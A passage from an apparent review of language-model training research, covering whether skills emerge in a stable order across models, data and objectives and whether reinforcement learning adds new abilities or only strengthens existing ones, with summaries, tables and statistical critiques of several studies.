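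The dispute has therefore narrowed. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some but not all reported jumps, and that it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect real changes inside the model. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey with nearly the same title as Wei and colleagues' paper, also finds that smooth scores remove only some of the jumps.

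A more practical reply is that some tasks are all or nothing. A phone number with nine correct digits out of ten reaches the wrong person, and a program with one fatal error doesn't run. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the choice of score depends on what counts as mastering the task, as well as on the mathematics. Someone dialling the number cares about the jump from 3% to 82% in fully correct numbers, even if the model improved smoothly on each digit.

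When answers are easy to check, repeated attempts make the jump matter less. A model with 70% accuracy per step has a 94% chance of completing a ten-step task at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

### Which orders survive

Measurement choices can change the order of emergence only within limits. If a model does at least as well on task A as on task B at every checkpoint, A will pass any shared threshold no later than B. Moving the threshold can reverse the order of two tasks only if their curves cross, as those for capitals and reversed words do between 200 and 300 billion tokens. Changing the scoring rule for one task is riskier because it moves that task's whole curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats emergence as a claim about a particular sequence of models and measured quantity. A claim about emergence order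 needs to specify at least these two things and the threshold.

Chance also has limits as an explanation. In Zhao and colleagues' counting task, no one-layer model could handle sequences twice the training length, whatever its width or seed, although all were nearly perfect at the training lengths. Where the outcome varies, researchers could report how often one skill preceded another, as in "A came first in 17 of 20 runs". A gap much larger than the variation between seeds is hard to attribute to chance.

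Whether skills appear suddenly is a separate question from whether their order is fixed. Two skills could each arrive in a jump, always in the same order, or improve smoothly in an order that changes with the random seed. The data view could therefore be right about the order even if Wei and colleagues are wrong about the jumps. If the sceptical view is right, an order should weaken when researchers repeat the runs, use smooth scores and match tasks by number of steps. There would also be no reason to expect unrelated models to learn two equally long tasks in the same order.

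## Does the order stay the same across models, data and pretraining objectives?

Models from different developers, trained on different text, learn simple skills in broadly the same order, which suggests that the order is not mostly chance. The measured agreement depends heavily on how researchers treat tasks that a model never learns. There is much less evidence on what would change the order.

Researchers first found such an order in grammar. *Probing Across Time* (2021) found that RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words, learned grammar quickly and facts more slowly. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen and colleagues, 2022) found that models with different architectures, training text and starting weights mastered grammatical constructions in a similar order. *Language acquisition: do children and language models follow similar learning stages?*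 (Evanson, Lakretz and King, 2023) found a systematic order across repeated training runs of GPT-2, with some stages matching those of young children. These studies did not settle whether the order arises because some skills are built from others.

### Ninety-one tasks in four model families

Liu and colleagues hypothesize that skills emerge during pretraining in a stable order, that this order is the same across models, and that models learn composite tasks no earlier than their components. They call this the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. They tested it on OLMo-2 (1, 7 and 13 billion parameters), OLMo-3 (7 billion), Pythia models (410 million to 12 billion), Amber (7 billion) and Crystal (7 billion). The checkpoints covered up to the first trillion tokens of training, though the Pythia runs end at 300 billion.

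Of the 91 tasks, 53 are simple and 38 are composites. Only an exact answer counts as correct. The tasks emerged roughly as follows.

| Order | Kind of task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest | Copying | gTpigTHK → gTpigTHK |
| Early | Changing case, finding a fact in a passage, resolving a pronoun | b → B |
| Middle | Word forms, then translation, capitals and simple logic | run → running |
| Late | Arithmetic in several steps, harder reasoning, many composites | 10, minus 3, times 4 → 28 |

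To compare two models, Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by emergence point in each and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. If d is the difference between a task's two ranks and there are n tasks without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical orders have a correlation of 1, unrelated orders about 0, and opposite orders −1. With a threshold of 80% accuracy, the correlations averaged .81 and ranged from .64 to .93. If the emergence times roughly follow a bell curve, two models with a correlation of .81 agree about which of two tasks came first about 81% of the time, and two models with a correlation of .64 agree about 73% of the time.

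Some individual pairs are more informative than the average.

| Models compared | ρ |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B | .93 |
| OLMo-2 1B and Pythia 1.4B | .92 |
| Amber 7B and Crystal 7B | .87 |
| OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-2 13B | .72 |
| OLMo-2 13B and Pythia 410M | .64 |

The smallest OLMo-2 model acquired capabilities in an order much closer to that of a similarly sized Pythia model than to that of the largest OLMo-2 model. Among these models, size therefore seems to affect the measured order more than the choice of training text does. One reason could be that small models fail the same tasks.

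### Agreement about what models fail to learn

Tasks that a model never learned all share the last rank, which can raise the correlation a lot. Suppose two models both fail the same 30 of the 91 tasks and learn the other 61 in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation would still be about .69, entirely because of the shared failures. With only 12 shared failures, it would be .34.

Liu and colleagues mention that models usually scored zero throughout training on composites that involved reversing a word. Twelve of the 38 listed composites do, such as turning "run" into "gninnur", so the models likely have at least a dozen failures in common.

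Agreement falls sharply when thresholds are set relative to each model's best score. The average correlation was .53 with the threshold at half of the best score and .50 with it at 80%. By the same conversion as before, two models would agree on about two-thirds of pairs. The correlation between Pythia 1.4B and OLMo-2 13B was only .08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with .66 under the fixed threshold of 80%.

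Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to weak models that pass a relative threshold while still nearly always wrong, which is a good reason to prefer fixed thresholds. But a relative threshold also ranks many tasks that a fixed threshold would leave tied for last, so it removes much of the agreement that comes from both models failing the same tasks. Both effects probably contribute. Computing the correlation with a fixed threshold, over only the tasks that both models learned, would separate them.

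Lucky guesses on small tests are less of a worry. Three of the logic tasks have only 12 true-or-false questions each, so a model that guessed would get at least 10 right about 2% of the time. Over 20 independent checkpoints, it would have roughly a one-in-three chance of appearing to learn the task. But the average correlation was still .79 when Liu and colleagues required a model to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row, and it was .86 with a fixed threshold of 50%.

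Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The text describes nine models, but the main table of correlations lists ten, including a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The appendix compares between 93 and 107 tasks per pair of models, although the suite is supposed to have 91. The paper also gives the spacing between checkpoints as 20 billion tokens, but 20 checkpoints over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. These inconsistencies don't threaten the broad result, but small differences between correlations are weak evidence.

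A more serious limit is that the tasks are simple. Liu and colleagues chose them so that a billion-parameter model could eventually do most of them, and the hardest are short arithmetic and reasoning problems. Finding that models learn to capitalize words, form plurals and translate in a consistent order doesn't show that the same is true of writing software, persuading people or planning.

### Do composites come after their parts?

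In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than any of its components. It emerged before one component in 19 cases, which Liu and colleagues call weak inversions, and before both in 3 cases, called strong inversions. If a composite and its two components emerged in random order, without ties, each outcome would occur about 25 times, so the result is far from chance. Liu and colleagues list only 38 composites and don't explain why there are 76 cases.

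Composites that a model never learned count as successes here, because they tie for last and so can't come before anything. If the reversed-word tasks make up the same proportion of the 76 cases as of the 38 listed composites, they automatically account for 24 of the 54 successes. The hypothesis would then hold in 30 of the other 52 cases (58%), still well above one-third. Some of those 30 successes would occur anyway, because chains of steps are learned later than single steps.

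The inversions may come from how the tasks were built. All three strong inversions involve the first-letter task. In the suite's example, the model reads a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", and answers "t", while the composites start from a single word, as in "afghanistan" → "A". The supposed component could therefore be harder than a composite that contains it.

Another composite task is to give the last letter of a reversed word. A model can do this by giving the first letter of the original word, without reversing anything. Liu and colleagues stress that their dependencies describe how they built the tasks, not necessarily how a model solves them. A model that learns tasks out of the expected order may therefore only have found a shortcut.

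### Predicting a learning curve from inside the model

If related skills develop together, a task's learning curve should resemble those of tasks the model handles in a similar way. Liu and colleagues tested this by trying to predict each composite task's curve from those of other tasks.

They first built a function vector for each task, a list of numbers that summarises the model's internal activity as it does the task. They gave the model prompts with worked examples, recorded the activity at the last token before the answer, and averaged it over the prompts that the model answered correctly. For most models they used the full activity at one layer, and for OLMo-2 13B the output of 15 selected attention heads. The similarity between tasks i and j, with vectors v_i and v_j, was

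K(i, j) = exp(−‖v_i − v_j‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards zero as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls.

They then removed one composite and predicted its accuracy at each point in training from the accuracy of the other tasks at the same point. Let y_t be the list of those accuracies at time t, K the table of similarities among the other tasks, and k the list of their similarities to the removed task. The prediction is

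k × (K + λI)⁻¹ × y_t,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the weights from becoming extreme. Similar tasks generally get more weight, with an adjustment for tasks that largely duplicate one another.

The predicted curves for 26 composite tasks had an average R² of .68 to .84, depending on the model, and an average error of 7 to 20 percentage points of accuracy. The prediction for translating French into English and capitalising the result was nearly exact in OLMo-2 7B, with an R² of .99 and an error of 1.7 points. R² was only .51 for translating English into French and capitalising the result.

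When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks as the basis for prediction, the error rose in every model, from an average of about 11 points to 24. R² fell in seven of the nine models but rose slightly in the other two. R² can rise along with the error because theirs is a squared correlation, which depends on a curve's shape but not its height. If true accuracy goes from 10% to 20% to 40% and the prediction goes from 40% to 50% to 70%, R² is 1 even though every prediction is 30 points too high.

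The simple tasks therefore provided much of the information about shape, but getting the level right required the other composites. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a "composition bottleneck", a difficulty that composites share but their components lack. Comparing each composite's accuracy with the product of its components' accuracies would test this interpretation.

R² also makes predictions of learning curves look more accurate than they are, because most of these curves rise. For example, the R² between a score that rises steadily over ten checkpoints and one that rises with the square of time is .95. The errors in percentage points are a better measure, and they are fairly small for most models when all tasks are included.

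The method reconstructs learning curves after the fact. Building a function vector requires correct answers, so the model must already do the removed task correctly at least sometimes. The prediction for each point in training also uses the other tasks' scores from that same point. The method could save a developer from testing every task at every checkpoint, but it can't be used to predict when a model will acquire a skill it doesn't have yet.

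### The same phases in different architectures

Liu and colleagues tested only transformers, the usual architecture for language models. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested transformers and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. These alternatives read text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary, whereas a transformer looks back over all the earlier tokens. The study covered 1,418 checkpoints, two training datasets and models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

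Michaelov and colleagues studied word predictions rather than skills. They tested how well simple statistics could explain the probability that a model gave to each word in about 78,000 sentence contexts, which they had checked were absent from the training text. They measured the word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability, which reflects how often it follows the previous four words in the training text, and how similar its meaning was to its context.

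Every model went through the same three phases. First, the influence of word frequency rose sharply, while the 5-gram probability had none. Then the influence of frequency fell as that of the 5-gram probability rose. Finally, both levelled off. At the peak of the frequency phase, the three statistics explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in a model's word probabilities. After the first steps of training, they always explained at least half.

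Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model on the same text in the same order, with six random seeds each. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities from any two runs correlated at .93 or higher, whether or not the runs shared an architecture. But these models had only 130 to 169 million parameters and saw about 2 billion tokens, so the result covers only the beginning of what a large model learns.

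The timing of the phases varied more than their order. Larger Pythia models generally reached each phase earlier than smaller ones, but in a pair of GPT-2 models the larger one reached them later. Large models also moved further from simple word frequency, and they began to outperform small models on standard benchmarks only in the last phase. This agrees with other evidence that circuits for copying from earlier text form after a network has learned the common word sequences.

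Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the next-word prediction objective may be the largest, and perhaps the decisive, cause of the phases. Their evidence supports this only by elimination. They saw the same phases when they changed the architecture, training text and model size, but they didn't test models with a different objective.

### Changing the text

Amber and Crystal provide a rough test of how the mixture of training text affects the order. Crystal's data leaned towards code, while Amber's leaned towards ordinary language. Their orders had a correlation of .87, above the average of .81 for all pairs of models. Crystal's order was even closer to that of OLMo-2 7B, with a correlation of .92. Training on a lot of code evidently didn't produce a completely different order.

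However, a high correlation can hide a large move by one skill. If one of 91 tasks jumps from 80th place to 10th and the 70 tasks in between each slip by one, the correlation between the old order and the new one is still .96. The result is therefore compatible with the quantization model, in which extra practice text can make a model learn a particular skill much earlier. A stable overall order would do little to reassure a developer worried about one dangerous capability. To learn more from Amber and Crystal, researchers would need to count how often each training mixture exercised each skill, and check whether skills appeared earlier in the model that practiced them more.

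In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model on formal derivations before it saw any ordinary text. They generated the derivations from 247 patterns of inference. In one pattern, the premises "P implies Q" and "P" lead to the conclusion "Q". The model read the premises, the steps so far and the goal, and learned to predict the next step. Randomly renaming the symbols discouraged it from memorising particular letters.

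After training a 254-million-parameter model on about 2.6 billion tokens of this material, Cheng and colleagues kept its main layers and replaced the parts tied to the logical vocabulary. They then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. For comparison, they started other models on sorting and set operations, on artificial languages of matching brackets, or directly on the web pages. They tested all the models on 17 of the tasks from Liu and colleagues.

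| Training before ordinary text | Final accuracy | ρ with the order learned from ordinary text alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | |
| Sorting and set operations | 76.8% | .77 (10 tasks) |
| Matching brackets | 80.3% | .80 (14 tasks) |
| Logical derivations | 87.4% | .80 (14 tasks) |

The model that began with logic reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text than the model without symbolic training. This figure depends on when each model reached 80%, which is a noisy measure. The latter model finished at 77.3%, so it must have passed 80% and then fallen back. Cheng and colleagues also kept only tasks on which at least one model with symbolic training had reached 80%, which could favour those models. The final gap of ten points is still large.

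Logic training helped most with word forms, reading comprehension and composites. It made little difference on a broad test of English grammar, where all four models reached about 80% within 10 to 25 billion tokens and then stayed close together. It also lowered the final perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, by only about 1%.

It is much less clear whether the logic training changed the order. The number of tasks differs between comparisons, apparently because Cheng and colleagues left out tasks that one of the models hadn't learned. That avoids the problem of shared failures but leaves very few tasks. With 14 tasks, a measured correlation of .80 is compatible with a true value from about .45 to .94.

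The order after logic agreed closely with the order after sorting (.90) and much less with the order after bracket matching (.56). Each kind had only one full run, so this difference could come from the material or from ordinary variation between runs. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that early training can speed up some skills much more than others, but only weak evidence about their order.

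### Changing the objective

Models can also be trained on the same text with different prediction tasks. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn about linguistic properties?*, trained versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, with five objectives. Two, including filling in masked words, seemed linguistically sensible. The other three seemed much less so, and one was to predict only the first character of each masked word. The researchers tested how well a small classifier could recover linguistic information, such as properties of a sentence's grammar, from the models' internal activity. The results differed little between the two kinds of objective.

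Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that the training objective had a large effect on which rule a model applied. One of their tasks, which Zhao and colleagues also used in their work on random seeds, was turning statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the structural rule (move the main verb's auxiliary) and a simpler one (move the first auxiliary), but the two rules gave different answers on the test sentences.

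The main comparison was between five ways of training on the same kind of examples.

| Objective | What the model predicts |
|---|---|
| Language modelling | Every word of the statement and the question |
| Sequence-to-sequence | The question, after a separate part of the network reads the statement |
| Prefix language modelling | The question only, with a single network |
| Classification | Which auxiliary the question starts with |
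| Cloze completion | The words missing from blanks where an auxiliary could stand |

Ahuja and colleagues used small models, with 12 to 25 million parameters, and ran each experiment with five seeds. Besides English questions, they tested German questions, passive sentences, changes of tense, and agreement between subject and verb. Nearly all the models got almost everything right on sentences like those in training. Only the models trained with language modelling consistently did well on the new kinds of sentence in all five tasks. Even so, they averaged about 75% on English questions, because some seeds reached 100% and others did much worse.

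A recurrent network, an older architecture, also learned the structural rule for English questions through language modelling but not through sequence-to-sequence training. This suggests that the objective matters in more than one architecture.

Prefix language modelling came closest to language modelling's results. In the version that Ahuja and colleagues mainly used, the network still reads from left to right, and the only difference from language modelling is that it isn't penalised for wrong guesses about the statement. With the best settings, this version matched language modelling on German questions and passive sentences. On English questions it averaged only 60%, though three of its five seeds were perfect. Training the network to predict the statement as well seems to make it more likely to learn the structural rule, but isn't always necessary.

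Ahuja and colleagues propose that a structural rule is simpler for a model that has to account for the whole text, even if moving the first auxiliary is simpler for a model that only has to form questions. They compared artificial grammars by how well each balanced simplicity against fit to the examples. Language models tended to learn the structural rule on datasets where the structural grammar had the better balance, and failed to learn it in a case where the other grammar did.

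Even with language modelling, the structural rule came late. Ahuja and colleagues looked for it inside the network by switching off selected attention heads without changing any other weights. After about 6,000 training steps, they could isolate a part of the network that moved the first auxiliary. After about 9,000, they could also isolate a part that followed the structural rule perfectly, although the complete model still scored only 5% on the new sentences. The same search found neither rule in networks with random weights, so selecting heads alone hadn't created them. Testing only the model's answers would therefore have dated this skill later than it first appeared in the network.

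The 2022 and 2024 results can both be right, because a classifier may find information about sentence structure inside a model that doesn't use it to answer. The training data also differed. Ordinary text contains many sentences that rule out a mistaken grammatical rule, but Ahuja and colleagues deliberately left such examples out. When they added 10,000 of them to the 100,000 training examples, the language model learned the structural rule reliably within a few thousand steps, and they could no longer find a part of the model that followed the wrong rule. The training objective may matter most when the training text is consistent with several rules.

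Neither study ranked a wide range of skills by when they emerged. RoBERTa, which was trained to fill in masked words, learned grammar before facts. This is a hint that the broad order can stay the same when the objective changes, but it is only one coarse comparison, and RoBERTa differs from today's models in many other ways.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could train one architecture with next-token prediction, masked-word prediction and a third objective, such as repairing damaged passages. Training with each objective on the same two mixtures of text, using about ten random seeds per combination, would take about 60 runs. *PolyPythias* includes 50 training runs of models with up to 410 million parameters, which suggests that this is feasible for small models. Checkpoints should be close together early in training, when many simple skills emerge.

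The two mixtures should differ in a planned way. One could include a hundred times as many examples of a few chosen skills as the other, with everything else as similar as possible. The test would also need pairs of tasks with the same number of steps and answer length. Since masked-word models don't naturally write free text, every model could choose from the same candidate answers.

The most important comparison is with repeated runs of the same recipe. Suppose next-token and masked-word models have orders with a correlation of .80. This means little until researchers know how well two next-token models agree with each other. A standard correction divides the correlation between recipes by the typical correlation within them:

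corrected ρ = ρ between recipes / √(ρ within the first × ρ within the second).

If repeated runs within each recipe agree at .85, the corrected value is .94, and the objective has hardly changed the order. If they agree at .95, the corrected value is .84, and the objective has probably changed the positions of some skills in the order. The calculation should include only tasks that all the models learned, and the tasks not learned under each objective should be reported separately.

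If the training data determines the order, models should learn the skills that their mixture includes more often earlier, whatever the objective, while most other skills keep their place. If the objective determines it, as Michaelov and colleagues suggest, models with the same objective should agree on the order more than models trained on the same text. If the sceptics are right, repeated runs of a single recipe should disagree about the order of the matched tasks nearly as much as runs of different recipes do.

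## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Researchers agree that reinforcement learning can change which of a model's skills is most reliable. Suppose a base model translates a sentence correctly in 40% of attempts and finds the bug in a program in 5%. If reinforcement learning on programs raises bug-finding to 80%, that skill overtakes translation, although the base model could already do both. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can also produce skills that the base model lacked. If it can't, pretraining determines which skills a model can have, and reinforcement learning only changes how reliable each one becomes.

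### Base models given many attempts

The best-known evidence that reward only brings out existing skills comes from pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, code and problems with images. The mathematics tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with RLVR applied directly to the base models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more problems on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts.

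Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average for a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But average pass@128, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts, falls from 96% to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model. After training, the number of problems it solved almost every time increased, but so did the number it never solved. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

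Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and 24 of them had at least one solution with sound reasoning. Of seven AIME problems, five had a sound solution, one did not, and one was unclear. These samples are small, but the base models also caught up on programming problems, where a wrong program has almost no chance of passing all the tests.

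The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm made little difference. With each of the six tested, the trained model's pass@1 was between 42.6 and 43.9 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. Making the trained model's output more random, to match the base model's variety, helped only slightly. But distillation, here fine-tuning on worked solutions from a stronger model, raised scores at every number of attempts. In these experiments, models learned new ways of solving problems from new text, which favours the data view.

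### Which existing skills reward brings out

Yue and colleagues couldn't inspect their models' pretraining data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of text. The mixtures included mathematics solutions in recognisable formats, some written as programs and some in prose. When the researchers then rewarded correct answers to GSM8K problems, the models quickly settled on a single format, and most of the gain in accuracy came during that switch. In their main example, pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end of training.

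Training usually made the model settle on its most accurate format. For example, one model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one program format and 28% in another, and training made it settle on the rarer format, which was more accurate. There was an exception when the researchers doubled the pretraining data in the more common format. The new model began with a similar split but settled on the more common format, although the other was still more accurate, and its overall accuracy fell. A larger model favoured prose where a smaller one with the same pretraining text had favoured programs. So even if reward only brings out existing skills, the pretraining text and the model's size affect which ones it brings out.

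In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it always chose the likeliest next token, but got right afterwards. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the original model.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
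| Share of the 29 problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The original model could solve all 29 problems. But they were easy for it, since it got them right in almost a quarter of attempts. The result is weak evidence about problems that a base model solves once in ten thousand attempts, if ever.

Du and colleagues also examined a related model using a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into often interpretable features. Only about ten features changed substantially during training. Those that grew stronger mostly marked arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the breaks between steps. Adding these features to the base model's activity raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5% to 19%, about the level that reinforcement learning had reached. The share of correct answers in any format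 changed much less, so most of the early gain came from putting answers in the required format. After another 2,000 steps of training, however, the share correct in any format had risen from 30% to 41%, so longer training improved more than formatting.

### Skills built from known parts

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that reward can add skills by combining old ones. In their artificial task, a model predicts what a function does to a string. The model first learned functions one at a time, without seeing the target combinations, and then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. In an invented example, a model that knows how to reverse a string (f) and double every letter (g) could learn to work out f(g(x)). Because the researchers controlled what the model had practised, they could judge more reliably than Yue and colleagues whether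 a skill was new. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reused 24 of the functions, added ten ways of passing results between them, and also found that reinforcement learning substantially improved accuracy on combinations.

Models trained with reinforcement learning also learn combinations in a particular order. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. An expression such as (7 − 3) × (5 + 2) splits evenly into two parts, while 7 + (3 × (5 − 2)) nests each part inside the next. The models mastered shallow, balanced expressions before deep, unbalanced ones, and they had lasting trouble with expressions that nest to the right. This order resembles the one Liu and colleagues found in pretraining, where composites mostly emerged after their components.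 The models also solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on, and with shapes of expression they hadn't seen.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they rewarded the models for solving puzzles, only when every move was right. For each position, they estimated how likely the model was to choose each legal move, averaging over 128 samples of its written reasoning.

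On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it more often raised correct moves with probabilities below 5% into the model's top three. It also more often strengthened an incorrect top-ranked move while the correct move stayed outside the top three. This mixture helps explain why pass@1 rose with training while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models.

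A move with a probability of 4% counts as present by the standard of Yue and colleagues, since a model has a 99.5% chance of making it at least once in 128 attempts. But if a solution needs three such moves and they are independent, its probability is about 1 in 16,000, and the model has less than a 1% chance of finding it in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning could therefore make a model more likely to find a long solution by strengthening moves that it already made occasionally.

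Pretraining still made a large difference in chess. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models that were pretrained on more games improved faster. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

### When strengthening amounts to adding

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability, which depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. A model that samples its answers gives almost every sequence of tokens some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to realistic numbers of attempts.

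Practice on short problems can make a long one learnable. Suppose a model gets each step right 10% of the time, with independent errors. On average, it solves a two-step problem once in 100 attempts and a ten-step problem once in 10 billion. The two-step problems give it enough successes to learn from. If practice on them raises its accuracy per step to 90%, it will solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time. The ability is new to anyone using the model, even though training only strengthened steps the model could already do.

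Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found something similar in models with 100 million parameters. They generated arithmetic word problems with a known number of operations and pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, the base model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost never those with 15 to 20. They then trained the base model with reinforcement learning on problems from different ranges. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

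Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that reinforcement learning on problems with 2 to 10 operations raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they call the edge of competence, raised pass@128 on those problems and on harder ones with 15 to 20. They conclude that the two sides of the debate had studied problems of different difficulty. In their view, pretraining covers ordinary mathematics and code benchmarks well, so these benchmarks resemble the problems with 2 to 10 operations.

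This reconciles much, but not all, of the evidence. The base model already solved nearly every problem with 2 to 10 operations within 128 attempts, so its pass@128 could hardly improve. The base models tested by Yue and colleagues could have improved, but training still lowered their scores at large k. Something besides good coverage must have contributed, such as the loss of variety in the trained models' answers.

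The same study also found that a small amount of pretraining data can determine whether reinforcement learning carries a skill over to a new setting. The researchers changed the setting of problems, for example by turning a puzzle about animals in zoos into one about teachers in schools. When simple problems in the new setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over. With 1%, a share that a developer could easily overlook, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

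### Support and component skills

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that we can't tell whether reinforcement learning adds abilities without first measuring the model it starts from. Qu proposes measuring support (the chance of sampling a complete correct solution) and how well the model does each component skill when it doesn't have to combine them.

| Support | Component skills | What Qu expects |
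|---|---|---|
| High | Strong | Reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more reliable |
| Low | Strong | The model must learn to combine its skills, and reward helps only if it sometimes succeeds |
| Low | Weak | The model needs other training on the missing skills first |
| High | Weak | The test of component skills is probably faulty |

A researcher would make both measurements before reinforcement learning starts. To test the components, the researcher splits a correct solution from an independent source into steps. For each step, the model gets the intermediate result and an instruction naming the operation. If it performs step j correctly with probability q_j, its coverage of the components is

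c = min(q_1, q_2, …, q_m),

the success rate on its weakest step, since one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution.

Another test gives the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measures how often it finishes it correctly. Call this rate H(t), where H(0) is the rate without help. The gap H(t) − H(0) indicates how much trouble the model has putting steps together. For example, a model that solves 2% of problems alone and 70% after two steps of help has a gap of 68 points. Some gap would appear even without this trouble, because help leaves fewer steps in which to make a mistake.

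To test the idea, Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48215 gives 82154 and then 12154. Every test problem was a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G. There are only 22 such sequences, so the task is tiny compared with real mathematics.

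Qu fine-tuned some copies of each model on F alone and others on both operations separately. Some copies then trained on 100 or 300 examples that mixed the two operations. Every copy then had the same 150 updates of reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct working. The table shows pass@1 on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning. The "after" figures are averaged over three random seeds.

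| Fine-tuning beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 mixed examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

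The models fine-tuned on F and G separately could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. Both Qwen models still solved none after reinforcement learning, though a hundred mixed examples were enough to overcome this failure. The group-comparison calculation predicts the failure, since a model that never succeeds has no successes to learn from.

Models that knew both operations also learned more from the mixed examples. After 100 mixed examples, the models that had practised only F still solved nothing, while those that knew both operations went on to reach success rates of 31% to 98%.

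Some gains went beyond reliability. For Qwen2.5 with both operations and 300 mixed examples, pass@64 rose from 53% to 97%, so after training the model could solve many problems it had previously failed in all 64 attempts. Qwen3 with the same preparation started at a pass@64 of 89%, and most of its gain was in pass@1.

Gemma seems to be an exception. After learning F and G separately, it solved none of the 150 test problems, yet reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. Qu later found that before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of those six exactly once, it succeeded in about 1 in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, it had a 64% chance of failing all 9,600 attempts on the test problems, so solving none was unsurprising. Reinforcement learning could still have built on the rare successes. This explanation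 is plausible, but Qu looked for it only after seeing the result, so it needs a new test.

Another result casts doubt on how component skills are measured. The models that learned F and then saw 300 mixed examples scored close to zero when asked to do G alone, although they sometimes used G correctly inside a longer sequence. They had evidently learned G only in that context. Qu accepts that the experiments don't yet show that testing components gives better predictions than support alone.

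### What the practice problems have to combine

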